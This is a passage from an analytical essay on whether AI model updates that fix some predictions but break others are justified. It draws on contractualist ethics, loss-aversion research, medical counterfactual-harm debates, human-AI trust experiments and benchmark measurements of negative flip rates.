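Expected gains also fail to persuade some people because they dislike risk. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) argues that people differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so some could reasonably reject a threshold that suits others. A cautious user might turn down a bet with an expected gain of one tag and a standard deviation of 2.2.

Even a user who would have accepted an update's risk beforehand may have a claim afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who look only at prospects cannot explain why the victims of a justified risk are owed compensation. Two cases from Frances Kamm support the idea that a good policy does not settle what to do in every case. Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. Far fewer would forbid a driver to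 brake for a pedestrian in front of the ambulance, even if braking meant that five patients died. Similarly, a photo company can justify releasing an update to everyone and still owe something to a user who reports that it broke the tag on her passport photo. Restoring one tag takes almost no effort, and the update's expected gain is no reason to refuse.

### Users whom the old model fails

The reply that an update is a good bet assumes that a user knows nothing that sets her apart from other users, but she usually has some idea of how well her searches work. This matters because an update can fix only wrong tags and break only correct ones.

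Suppose the old model was right on 80% of photos overall. If the update corrects 6% of all tags, it corrects 30% of the wrong ones, and if it breaks 4% of all tags, it breaks 5% of the right ones. Suppose these two rates are the same in every library. Users with 50 photos can then expect very different results:

| Correct tags before the update | Expected corrections | Expected breakages | Expected change |
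|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.6 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 1.25 | +6.25 |

Anyone with more than about 43 correct tags should expect to lose. The user with 48 resembles Jeb, an Amish farmer in an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who lives under a flight path and runs a small risk from falling debris though he has no wish to fly. One reply to Jeb is that he should judge a broader principle than the one about aeroplanes, since he too benefits from a society in which people may pursue their own goals at some small risk to others. The photo company could similarly reply that a general policy of improving the model may be what gave this user 48 correct tags.

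The user with 25 correct tags has a complaint against withholding the update, because she would miss out on about six more, while the best-served user would be spared a loss of only about two. Under Scanlon's comparison, the best-served user should withdraw her objection to the update. The case for updating is stronger still if, as Parfit suggests, worse-off people have stronger claims. Users who lose out when the old model is kept may find it harder to complain, because they never had the searches that the new model would have given them.

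Helping the worst served can conflict with helping the most people. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, examines this tension in public health, where the principle of saving the greater number can favour policies that do less for those most at risk. If an update lowers accuracy on scanned prints from 60% to 55% and raises it on digital photos from 82% to 85%, the owners of the scans, who already had the worst tags, also lose the most. The company can't defend this update as a way to help the users whom the old model served worst, because it harms them.

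### Photo tags and diagnoses

Most mistagged photos do little harm. If one missing "beach" tag could block an update, the company could hardly improve its service, and every user would have a reason to reject that rule. An expected gain is usually an adequate answer to a complaint this small, unless the company ignored a group it knew the update would harm.

A missed diagnosis is a far more serious loss. Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer, and an update to a model that reads medical scans finds 60 cancers that the old model missed but misses 40 that the old model found. Harsanyi's observer would approve of the update, and so would Scanlon, who lets the numbers decide when the strongest complaints on both sides are equally serious. Taurek could accept it if the patients had agreed to the policy without knowing which group they would be in. The repetition reply doesn't help here, because a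 patient whose cancer goes undetected may not live to benefit from the next 15 updates.

The theories lead to different conclusions when the benefits are small and the harms are grave. An update might identify harmless rashes more accurately for millions of people but miss a few melanomas that the old model caught. Harsanyi's observer would accept the update if enough people benefited, but Scanlon would not. In an example of his that Politika retells, a man named Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones even if this interrupts the match, however many people are watching, because no viewer's disappointment comes close to what Jones is suffering.

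Frick's approach can also protect a known victim too strongly. In one case, rescuers can either save a trapped miner or spend the money on safety work that would lower the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 1,000 colleagues. The miner faces certain death without rescue, so his complaint outweighs any single colleague's, even though the safety work is expected to save 20 lives. Rüger reports that Frick accepts that the theory "goes too far" here and must be supplemented by other principles. A hospital could face a similar choice if it knew that the new model would fail one particular patient, but keeping the old model meant missing 20 cancers in people it could not yet identify.

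A hospital can often do better than choose one model for everybody by running both and sending the patients they disagree on to a doctor. That group would include the 60 patients whom only the new model diagnoses and the 40 whom only the old one does, along with some healthy people. The main burden would be the doctor's time and the extra examinations. Contractualists judge a policy against all the available alternatives, so when the hospital can carry out these checks, an expected gain of 20 diagnoses does not justify missing the 40.

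## Whether a new error should count for more than a corrected one

A hospital may have a doctor check every scan on which two models disagree, but nobody will do the same for billions of holiday photos. The photo company has to decide how many corrected tags make up for a new error, and claim (c) is that it takes more than one. That could be true because users make plans that depend on old answers, because people feel losses more strongly than gains, because causing harm is morally worse than withholding a benefit, or because existing arrangements deserve some protection. A useful test of each reason is whether it still applies when the old tag was right and the user never noticed.

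### Plans that depend on the old answer

Suppose a user knows that searching for "passport" brings up a photo of her passport, so she keeps no other copy. If an update breaks the photo's tag and she finds out at the airport, she may miss her flight. Fixing the same tag for another user does less good, because he never expected the search to work and put a copy in a folder years ago. Träuble and colleagues repeat a more dangerous example from Bansal and colleagues, in which drivers learn when they can trust a car's autopilot and an update then makes what they learned wrong.

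Negative flips do disrupt users' habits, but so can other changes to a model's answers. A user who has learned that the old model tags her dog as "cat" can find the dog by searching for "cat". That search stops working if an update corrects the tag to "dog", or if it changes the tag to "fox", which is equally wrong. A user's reliance on an answer is therefore a reason not to change it, whether the answer is right or wrong.

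If the user never noticed that a tag was right, she had no plans that depended on it. She may still trust the search in general, and keep no folders because most things she looks for turn up. But an update that raises her own accuracy makes that trust more justified, so it gives no reason to count broken tags more heavily. Trust in a particular kind of search can give a reason. If her train tickets have always turned up and the new model is worse at tickets, she may rely on the search for a ticket she has never looked for before and not find it.

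### Losses that people feel more strongly

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Most people dislike a bet with an even chance of winning or losing the same sum. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended the idea to choices without risk. In one experiment they discuss, some people received a coffee mug and named a price for selling it, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, yet the owners valued the mug at about $7 and the choosers at about $3. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that losses weigh roughly twice as much as gains.

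A user who never noticed a correct tag is like the choosers, because she doesn't think of the tag as something she has. If a search fails to find a picture, she is annoyed, but she would be just as annoyed if the old model had mistagged it.

Even for tags a user knows about, how much a new error counts relative to a corrected one depends on her reference point, the state against which she judges gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman say this is usually a person's current position, but that expectations can shift it. A user who expects the search to find everything will experience every wrong tag as a loss, including those left by the old model. Correcting one of them then removes a loss, which should matter as much to her as a new error. Loss aversion makes a new error count twice as much as a corrected one only if her reference point is her present set of tags, mistakes included.

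Gal and Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, deny that losses generally outweigh gains. They argue that many of the classic experiments confuse a dislike of losing with a reluctance to act, because an owner keeps the mug by doing nothing. If they are right, those experiments are weak evidence about photo updates, where the company changes the tags and the user does nothing either way. Mrkva and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, defended loss aversion with data from more than 17,000 people, though they found it weaker among people who knew more about the product.

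Regret is a related feeling. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, use a formula from the economist David Bell. If a choice turns out worse than the alternative by an amount d, the person feels regret of e^(λd) − 1. If it turns out better by d, the person feels "rejoicing" of 1 − e^(−λd). The constant λ sets how sensitive the person is. Dividing regret by rejoicing gives

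regret ÷ rejoicing = e^(λd)

Under Bell's formula, the ratio is close to 1 when little is at stake and rises quickly with the stakes, so no single ratio could suit tags for both sunsets and passports. Regret also requires knowing how the alternative would have turned out, and a user who never saw the old tag doesn't know that.

### Causing a harm or withholding a benefit

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) begin *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a runaway trolley kill five people or steer it into one. They connect it with the medical principle "do no harm", which they take to mean that killing a patient with a drug is worse than failing to save one by withholding it. By analogy, a company harms a user when it makes a correct tag wrong, but only fails to help her when it leaves a wrong tag in place.

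Shiffrin (1999) gives a well-known argument for such an asymmetry in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*. A rich man drops gold ingots from a plane as presents for the people of an island, and one ingot breaks an islander's arm. The islander is now rich and may be glad that it happened, but Shiffrin argues that the donor still wronged him. It is acceptable to break an unconscious person's arm to rescue him from something worse, but not to give him a bonus he never asked for.

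How Shiffrin's argument applies to an update depends on what the corrections do. A corrected sunset tag is a bonus, but a correction that reveals a missed tumour prevents a serious harm, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the old diagnostic model. Shiffrin also does not define harm as being worse off than before, so being unable to find an urgently needed document is equally bad whether the old model or the new one mistagged it.

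The company's own model also made the old errors, so leaving them in place is closer to refusing to repair one's own mistake than to failing to help a stranger. But the correct tags came from the company too, which raises the question of whether it may take back help it gave. McMahan (1993) discusses such cases in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*. In one, a worker seals a pipe that is leaking poison, then returns a year later and removes the seal. He kills the people who drink the water, even though he had protected them before. By contrast, a boy who is holding back a flood with his finger in a dike only allows the flood if he gives up, because the protection depended on his continuing effort.

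A stored tag stays in place without further work, like the seal. If a service instead computes a fresh answer for every search, its old correct answers last only as long as it keeps running the old model, so retiring that model is more like the boy giving up. The moral objection is therefore stronger when an update overwrites stored predictions than when a service stops running an old model.

The distinction between harming and failing to help can be a reason to count a new error for more even if the user never notices the error. A thief who takes money from an account that the owner never checks has still harmed her. But the user must have something to lose. If she would never have looked for the picture, breaking its tag doesn't harm her and correcting it wouldn't have helped her. Someone can also accept the distinction without knowing whether one broken tag outweighs two corrections or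 ten.

### Protecting what is already there

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggest a way to detect unjustified attachment to the status quo. People who oppose a change should ask whether they would welcome the opposite change. If they would oppose that too, they need to explain why things are best exactly as they are.

A cost ratio r above 1 can lead a company to reject changes in both directions. Update B, with 12 corrections and 10 breakages per hundred tags, scores 12 − 20 = −8 at a ratio of 2, so the company would reject it. If the company had installed the more accurate model first, switching to the less accurate one would correct 10 tags and break 12, for a score of 10 − 24 = −14, and the company would reject that change too. It would keep whichever model came first whenever the number of corrections per breakage lies between 1/r and r.

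In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) point out that change brings burdens of its own and that people may resist an improvement if it reduces their control. Those burdens can justify preferring the existing model if somebody bears them, such as by having to learn a new system. But they come from change itself, so the company should count them separately from the errors. If the user never noticed a tag, changing it imposes no such burden, and the company has no reason to keep the tag just because it came first.

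Most pictures in a large library are probably like this. Their owner doesn't rely on the tags and wouldn't miss them, so the moral objection to breaking them is weak. A ratio close to 1 is reasonable for these pictures, and a higher one for answers she is known to use.

### A tag that goes right, wrong, right

Giving losses extra weight has an odd consequence when a company updates its model more than once. Let a gained correct tag be worth 1 and a lost one cost 2. Here is how a tag scores under three successive models:

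| Tag under the three models | Score for the flips | Models that got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 0 | 3 |
| Right, wrong, right | −2 + 1 = −1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right, wrong | +1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

The tag in the second row ends where it began, but with a net cost of 1. At a cost ratio of r, each such return adds r − 1 to the total, so the ratio must be 1 for the total to depend only on the starting and final tags.

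A temporary error harms a user if it has effects that the correction cannot undo. She may have missed a flight, spent an evening retagging her photos, or given up on the search. If she didn't look for the picture while the tag was wrong, the error did her no harm, but the score still counts it. The score is also the same whether the error lasted one night or three years, so it cannot measure how much the error harmed her.

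The third and fourth rows are stranger, because a tag that was right for a while scores worse than one that was never right. This implies that the user would have been better off without the correct answer, which makes sense only if she came to depend on it.

Scoring each update separately can also change the company's decision. For example, two successive updates to a model that tags a library of 100 pictures might each correct six tags and break four. The second update restores all four tags that the first one broke, corrects two others, and breaks four of the six that the first one corrected. If a new error counts twice as much as a corrected one, each update scores 6 − 8 = −2 and the company should reject both. But going directly from the first model to the third corrects four tags and breaks none, for a score of +4, so the company should accept the third model if it never released the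 one in between.

Gelman and Mikhaeil describe a similar effect in gambling. One lottery gives a 60% chance of $100. Another gives a 50% chance of $100 and, if that fails, a second draw with a 20% chance of $100, so the overall chance is also 60%. If uncertainty reduces a lottery's value by 10% at each stage, and a certain $100 is worth 1, the first lottery is worth 0.54 and the second is worth 0.531, because the reduction applies twice to any winnings from the second draw.

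A better measure would count the searches that failed while the tag was wrong and add a penalty for each habit the user had to change. A company without records of these could instead compare each new tag with the last one the user saw, so that an error that appeared and was corrected between two searches would not count.

### The same dispute in medicine

Statisticians have been arguing about the same weights in medical treatment. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But out of every 100 patients, the first treatment saves 30 and kills none, while the second saves 40 and kills 10 who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues write that doctors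 favour the first, and propose giving harms extra weight so that an algorithm would favour it too.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use similar weights. Suppose a treatment gains u for each patient it helps and loses r × u for each patient it harms. Leaving aside the cost of the treatment, treating everybody is worthwhile if the average effect exceeds (r − 1) times the share of patients harmed. This is the same break-even condition as for updates. A randomised trial, like an A/B test, can estimate the average effect but not how many people were harmed.

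Kallus calculates how much trial data can reveal about the share of patients harmed. Without further information about the patients, that share can be as high as the old treatment's success rate or the new one's failure rate, whichever is smaller. If 80% recover under the old treatment and 82% under the new one, the new treatment might harm nobody or as many as 18%. If a harm counts twice as much as a benefit, the new treatment is worthwhile only if it harms fewer than 2%, and the trial cannot show whether it does. Knowing more about the patients narrows the range, but Kallus proves that it gives an exact figure only if, for practically every kind of patient, the outcome of at least one treatment is certain.

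Ben-Michael and colleagues respond by choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall against an alternative. When they applied this method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommendations varied substantially with the weights and the alternative used for comparison. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) identifies the weightings that avoid this uncertainty. With only two treatments, those weightings rank policies exactly as some ordinary measure of results would, so they no longer express a special concern about harm.

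In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call the whole approach "dangerously misguided". In one of their examples, 49% of men recover with treatment and 21% without it. The figures imply that no man would recover both with and without it, so treatment saves 49% and harms 21%. A doctor who gives each harm three times the weight of a benefit compares 49 with 63 and withholds the treatment. Only 21% of the men then recover, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

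In the same example, asking the men whether they want the treatment does more good than any choice of weights. Men who want it never recover without it, men who don't want it never recover with it, and 70% recover if each gets what he wants. Similarly, choosing between two models for each picture could do more good than accepting or rejecting an update as a whole.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, say they promote neither side, but warn that more people will generally die if policymakers give harms more weight than equal benefits. They add that patients can almost never find out whether a treatment saved or harmed them, so nobody can check afterwards whether the policy achieved its aim. They note that doctors can meet the standard of due care by prescribing a new treatment that does as well on average as the old one, even if it harms some patients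 whom the old one would have helped. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024), they argue that people who count individual harms and people who look only at average results will make the same decisions in uncontroversial cases.

Gelman and Mikhaeil test the weights with a game of Russian roulette. A player can swap a gun that kills with probability 1/6 for one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the swap saves him in 6 cases out of 42 and kills him in 5. If deaths caused by the swap count double, the swap scores 6 − 10 = −4, so under that weighting he should keep the more dangerous gun. Update B has the same proportions of corrections and breakages.

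Gelman and Mikhaeil think unequal weights can be more reasonable when fixed differences between people determine who is harmed. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails in the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the seventh with a different condition. The odds are the same as in roulette, but switching antidotes now harms particular people because of their genes. Suppose instead that a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and can arrange to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. Who loses is fixed but arbitrary, and Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest it could make sense to treat this as chance. A user with scanned prints that the new model handles badly is like a patient with a genetic condition, while a user whose newly wrong tags follow no pattern is more like the customers.

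Koch and colleagues reply that the weights are coherent. They prove that preferences of this kind can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the description of each outcome includes what would have happened otherwise. They also apply the roulette numbers to a judge choosing between releasing arrestees and imposing cash bail. Bail prevents a new arrest in 14% of cases and causes a new arrest in 12%, and they argue that a judge may reasonably give more weight to the harm done by the state. By the same reasoning, a user can coherently distinguish a tag that was right all along from one that is right again after an error, though the proof doesn't show that she has any reason to care about the difference.

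Counting who gains and who loses can cause another problem when outcomes have more than two grades. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three ways of managing tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of the patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. Yet no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. Similarly, if a company counted how many pictures moved up or down in the search results, it could approve a series of updates that led back to the original model. This cannot happen with tags that are simply right or wrong if r is at least 1, because every update that passes the test then raises accuracy.

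### What a label can settle

Much of the medical dispute arises because nobody can see what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. A photo company has both models' tags and lacks only the correct labels, so a range like the 0 to 18% in the treatment example would shrink to a single number if the library's owner labelled the pictures on which the models disagree. Labelling a random sample of them would give a good estimate. Sarvet and Stensrud's objection that nobody can check the policy afterwards does not apply, because anyone with the correct label can check whether the old model got a picture right and the new one got it wrong. Dawid and Senn's ethical objection still applies, since a ratio above 1 can make a company reject an update that would give people more correct answers.

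Labels don't show how much harm each error does. The company could repeat a user's failed search with the old tags and see whether her passport photo turns up, but it couldn't find out whether she would then have caught her flight. With medical scans, a later biopsy may show which of two models was right about a tumour. But if the doctor followed the wrong one and the patient died, nobody can observe whether following the right one would have saved him.

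## Experiments on how people cope with updated systems

Users who plan around a model's old answers can lose out when an update changes them, and experiments can show how. Bansal and colleagues start with the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which discharged patients will soon return to hospital, so that she can decide who should join a costly support programme. The model is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

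Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old model's 50 errors all concerned younger people, and the new model's 20 errors all concern the elderly, so the update corrects 50 predictions and introduces 20 new errors. But she never trusted the old model on younger patients. If she caught more than 30 of its errors herself, fewer than 20 affected her decisions. If she now accepts every prediction about the elderly, all 20 new errors will affect her decisions.

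### A game with a fallible assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with an online game. Players sorted box-like objects into "defective" and "not defective" with the help of an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so nobody could learn to do the task alone. Marvin made its errors on objects with particular visible features, such as blue squares, so players could learn when it failed. In each round they either accepted Marvin's answer or chose "compute", which always solved the task but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Players saw their reward after every round.

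The players, hired on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, played 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The region of error stayed the same for one group, narrowed for another (for example, from blue squares to small blue squares), and moved for the third, so that Marvin now failed on objects it used to get right. Team performance improved when the update caused no new errors outside the region where players had learned not to trust Marvin. When the region moved, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn again when to trust it.

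The payoffs explain how a better assistant can lower a player's earnings. Suppose the old errors covered 20% of objects and the new ones cover a different 15%, so that the update corrects 20% of answers and breaks 15%. Expected earnings over 75 rounds then depend on which answers the player accepts:

| Answers the player accepts | Old Marvin | New Marvin |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | $0.00 | $0.75 |
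| Those outside the old region of error | $2.40 | $0.15 |
| Those outside the current region of error | $2.40 | $2.55 |

The update helps a player who never learned Marvin's weaknesses, but one who learned them and keeps using the old rule loses nearly all her earnings. If she works out his new weaknesses perfectly, she earns only 15 cents more than she did before the update.

The cost ratio also depends on what the player has learned. If she accepts every answer, a new error costs her 20 cents and a correction gains her 20 cents, so the ratio is 1. If she still uses the old rule, a new error also costs her 20 cents, but a correction gains her nothing because she keeps computing those answers herself, so no number of corrections can make up for the error. Once she has learned the new region, a newly wrong answer costs her the 4 cents she used to earn on it and a newly right one gains her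 4 cents, so the ratio is 1 again.

So the game supports a high ratio during the period when a user's knowledge is out of date. It doesn't show how high the ratio is elsewhere, because the researchers chose the 16-cent penalty to imitate high-stakes work. The game's errors also followed an unusually simple rule. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the longer version of their paper, that players learn a region of error more easily when fewer features define it and the errors are not random. A photo model's errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", so its users may have less knowledge that an update can make obsolete.

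The game differs from private, unlabelled data mainly in its feedback. A player who loses 16 cents on an accepted answer knows at once that Marvin was wrong, and after a few such losses she can change her rule. If the game hid the rewards, she might go on earning 15 cents instead of $2.40 for as long as she played. The owner of a photo library would recognise a cat that turned up in a search for "dog", but she has no sign that the search has left out a dog. With heart-rate data, a user might not recognise an error even when looking at it. Without feedback, the harm could therefore last longer than it did in the game, though it is also harder for a user to form habits that fit the old model.

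### Trust after a run of errors

A person who sees a system fail may rely on it less even after it recovers. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured this with bets in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each question, participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they were correct.

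Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. One group saw only these normal answers. Another group saw ten of them, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. After the five errors, this group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group. Their judgements were also less accurate, with 78% correct against 89%, and they earned about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

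The effect faded slowly if at all. In a further experiment that varied the number of confident errors, people who had seen five were still betting 5.3 cents after question 40, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. A single confident error had no statistically clear effect on bets. Additional errors beyond about five did not lower bets further, but they did lower earnings. From the 19th question on, participants who had seen no confident errors earned 207 cents, those who had seen five earned 158, and those who had seen nine earned 118.

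In the betting game, the AI was as reliable in the last 45 questions as in the first ten, but people who had seen the errors in between still earned less. This gives some support to penalizing updates when a tag goes from right to wrong and back to right over three models.

The experiment can't show how many corrections would offset one new error, because nobody updated the AI and it never corrected an old mistake. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared two kinds of misleading confidence. Five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence reduced later earnings to 4.2 cents per question. This was nearly as damaging as the five confident errors, although bets fell less. Both are harms, so comparing them doesn't show how many benefits would offset one harm.

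### Whether people notice a new model

In these games people could see that something had gone wrong. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people can tell that a model has changed when nobody announces it. They recruited 252 people online to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. In each of eight trials, a participant saw one portrait and a ranked list of similar faces, and looked for other pictures of the same person. The list came from either the 2017 or the 2021 version of a Microsoft facial recognition model, picked at random, and participants were not told which.

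On these portraits, the new version found 76% of the true matches and returned 20 faces on average, while the old one found 54% and returned 378. After every trial but the first, participants saw the number of results from that trial and the previous one, and said whether they thought the model had changed. They were right in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, about the same as chance.

Mohanty and colleagues report that participants were better at detecting a change (57% correct) than at detecting that nothing had changed (38%). This means that participants reported a change more often when there was none (62%) than when there was one. They seem to have had a habit of answering "different" and no ability to detect changes. Their answers depended on how accurate each model had seemed, which varied from portrait to portrait.

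Participants still rated the new model higher, at 34 against 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. People can apparently respond to better results without being able to say that the model has changed. The participants' own work improved modestly. They picked out 63% of the true matches in the new model's lists and 56% in the old model's, with no significant difference in how often their picks were correct. These percentages count only matches that appeared in the list, so they leave out the benefit of the extra matches the new model retrieved.

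If people miss a change this large, they would probably miss an update that breaks 4% of their photo tags. That conclusion is less safe for a system's regular users, since participants had only eight trials and no stake in the pictures. In a second study, ten active members of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits, each investigated ten photos over two weeks and could switch between the two models at any time. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both for 19. One member could discover that a face in second place on the old model's list was missing from the new model's list only because the old model was still available.

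### Chatbots that seem to get worse

Newer work on language models shows how hard it is to tell from experience that a model has been updated. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that Mistral moved the research account to a new interface while daily answers were being collected from several chatbots. The most visible sign was a new name for the private-chat option. The average score that Mistral's chatbot gave to presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and its comments became about three times as long. These are opinions with no answer key, so nobody can say whether the new scores are better, but a user who knew the old chatbot would now be consulting a different one.

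Users also commonly make the opposite mistake and complain about models that have not changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared among votes from the same internet address on the same pair, so newcomers with higher standards can't fully explain it. Harder questions may explain part of the rise, but it remained after the analysis allowed for several measures of difficulty.

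In 2024, the better model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes in which people chose a winner. People had changed their standards for an acceptable answer but still compared two answers in the same way. A provider checking whether an update made things worse should therefore show users the old and new answers side by side, without saying which is which, and give little weight to complaints that the service has declined.

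Rising standards also weaken the argument that loss aversion justifies a high cost ratio. Users whose expectations rise with the best products on the market will not use their current tags, mistakes included, as the reference point.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) looked at the chat logs of 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then chose to try GPT-4. It suggests that such a switch may restart the exploration that beginners go through. These users knew they were changing models, whereas a silent update gives users no reason to explore.

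### Deciding whether to accept an update

Announcing updates and asking for consent would help only if users can tell good updates from bad ones. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people watched a simple agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, they corrected moves they disagreed with, and the software selected the available strategy that best matched their corrections to replace the agent's current one. In the group where the new strategy took over automatically, it helped on the grid the participant had just corrected in 74% of comparisons, but raised the agent's average score across 18 test grids in only 65%.

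The researchers warned the other groups that updates can make performance worse, showed them the old and new strategies side by side, and let them reject the update. One group saw both strategies on the grid they had just corrected. When an update failed to improve the average score, this group rejected it only 42.0% of the time. Another group saw the grid on which the two strategies' scores differed most, and rejected such updates 72.7% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations.

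The photo library's owner would face the same problem if she tried out a new model on a few favourite searches. Her provider couldn't directly use the more effective demonstration, because the researchers chose the grid by comparing scores, which requires knowing what counts as a good result. But software on her device could show her some of the pictures that the two models tag differently, and she can tell for herself whether a picture shows a dog. For a health record, she would need a doctor to judge the answers on which the models disagree.

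### Users who never find out

In two experiments, participants were never told the right answers, which users with private, unlabelled data usually lack too. In *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), participants judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous with the help of a model that gave a prediction and the two features behind it. Halfway through, the researchers announced an update. Everyone saw the same predictions afterwards, but some participants saw the features the old model would have highlighted, while others saw almost none of them. Participants noticed when the explanations changed, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the change affected how often they followed the model.

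In a second task, predicting whether borrowers would default on loans, people already had opinions about what matters. Their stated trust in the updated model rose or fell with how well its explanations fitted those opinions. The predictions were identical across groups and only the explanations differed, so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in trust. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how people react to negative flips without feedback.

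In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), 301 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to meet again. Everybody worked with a model that was right on 70% of the first 20 cases, but Lu and Yin varied whether it agreed with 40%, 70% or 100% of most people's confident guesses. In the next ten cases, all the models gave the same advice, but people who had experienced more agreement followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

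Without labels, a user may welcome an update that repeats her own mistakes and distrust one that corrects them. Someone who wrongly believes that her irregular heartbeat is harmless might mistake an updated model's correct warning for an error. Her reaction would therefore be poor evidence of whether the update had harmed her.

When Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 other people and revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, people relied on the model more when that figure was higher, and how often it agreed with them no longer had a clear effect. The figure was helpful because it described the cases they had just worked on. A photo company can publish only its accuracy on other people's pictures. Users might defer to that average just as readily, including those whose own results had got worse.

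### How one could measure the cost ratio

None of these experiments measured the cost ratio. The Civil War diary study came closest, because participants who had both models chose the new one for twice as many photos as the old one. But they were choosing a model for each photo, and many judged by the length of the lists. One participant liked the old model's long lists because a match might be far down, while another gave up after the first 50 faces.

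A direct test would let people compare two versions of a search on their own pictures, with every changed tag checked, and then choose which version to keep. If the new version broke ten tags, the researchers could vary the number it corrected until people were equally likely to choose either version. If that happened at 20 corrections, the ratio of corrections to broken tags would be 2. Half of the participants should have used the old version for months beforehand, and the other half should never have used it. Bansal's game suggests that the first group would require more corrections, at least until they had learned where the new version fails.

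## Benchmark tests of how many correct answers an update breaks

Nobody has yet measured the cost ratio on people's own pictures. The negative flip rate, the other number in the break-even condition, is easier to measure where labels exist, because researchers can run both models on the same benchmark and count the answers that change from right to wrong.

### Early measurements

Yan and colleagues assumed equal gains and losses when they gave the 5.2% flip rate for two identical classifiers, expressed as a share of all test pictures. They also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, twice and counted the flips directly. Both copies were wrong on about 30% of pictures, but on 6.4% of all pictures the first copy was right and the second was wrong, which is 9.2% of the first copy's correct answers.

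If the two copies had made their errors independently, the flip rate would have been the first copy's accuracy times the second's error rate, or about 21%. The measured rate is less than a third of that, so the copies mostly failed on the same pictures. More accurate replacements also broke some correct answers. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, but 4.9% of all pictures went from right to wrong. When a much stronger network replaced AlexNet, an early design, about 3% did.

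Bansal and colleagues found far larger losses in predictions about people. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They trained the old model on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000, then averaged the scores over 500 repetitions. With logistic regression, a simple statistical method, the score was 0.72 for predicting whether a convict would reoffend, 0.66 for whether a borrower would default and 0.40 for whether a patient would die in hospital. With a small neural network, the scores were 0.53, 0.63 and 0.76 respectively.

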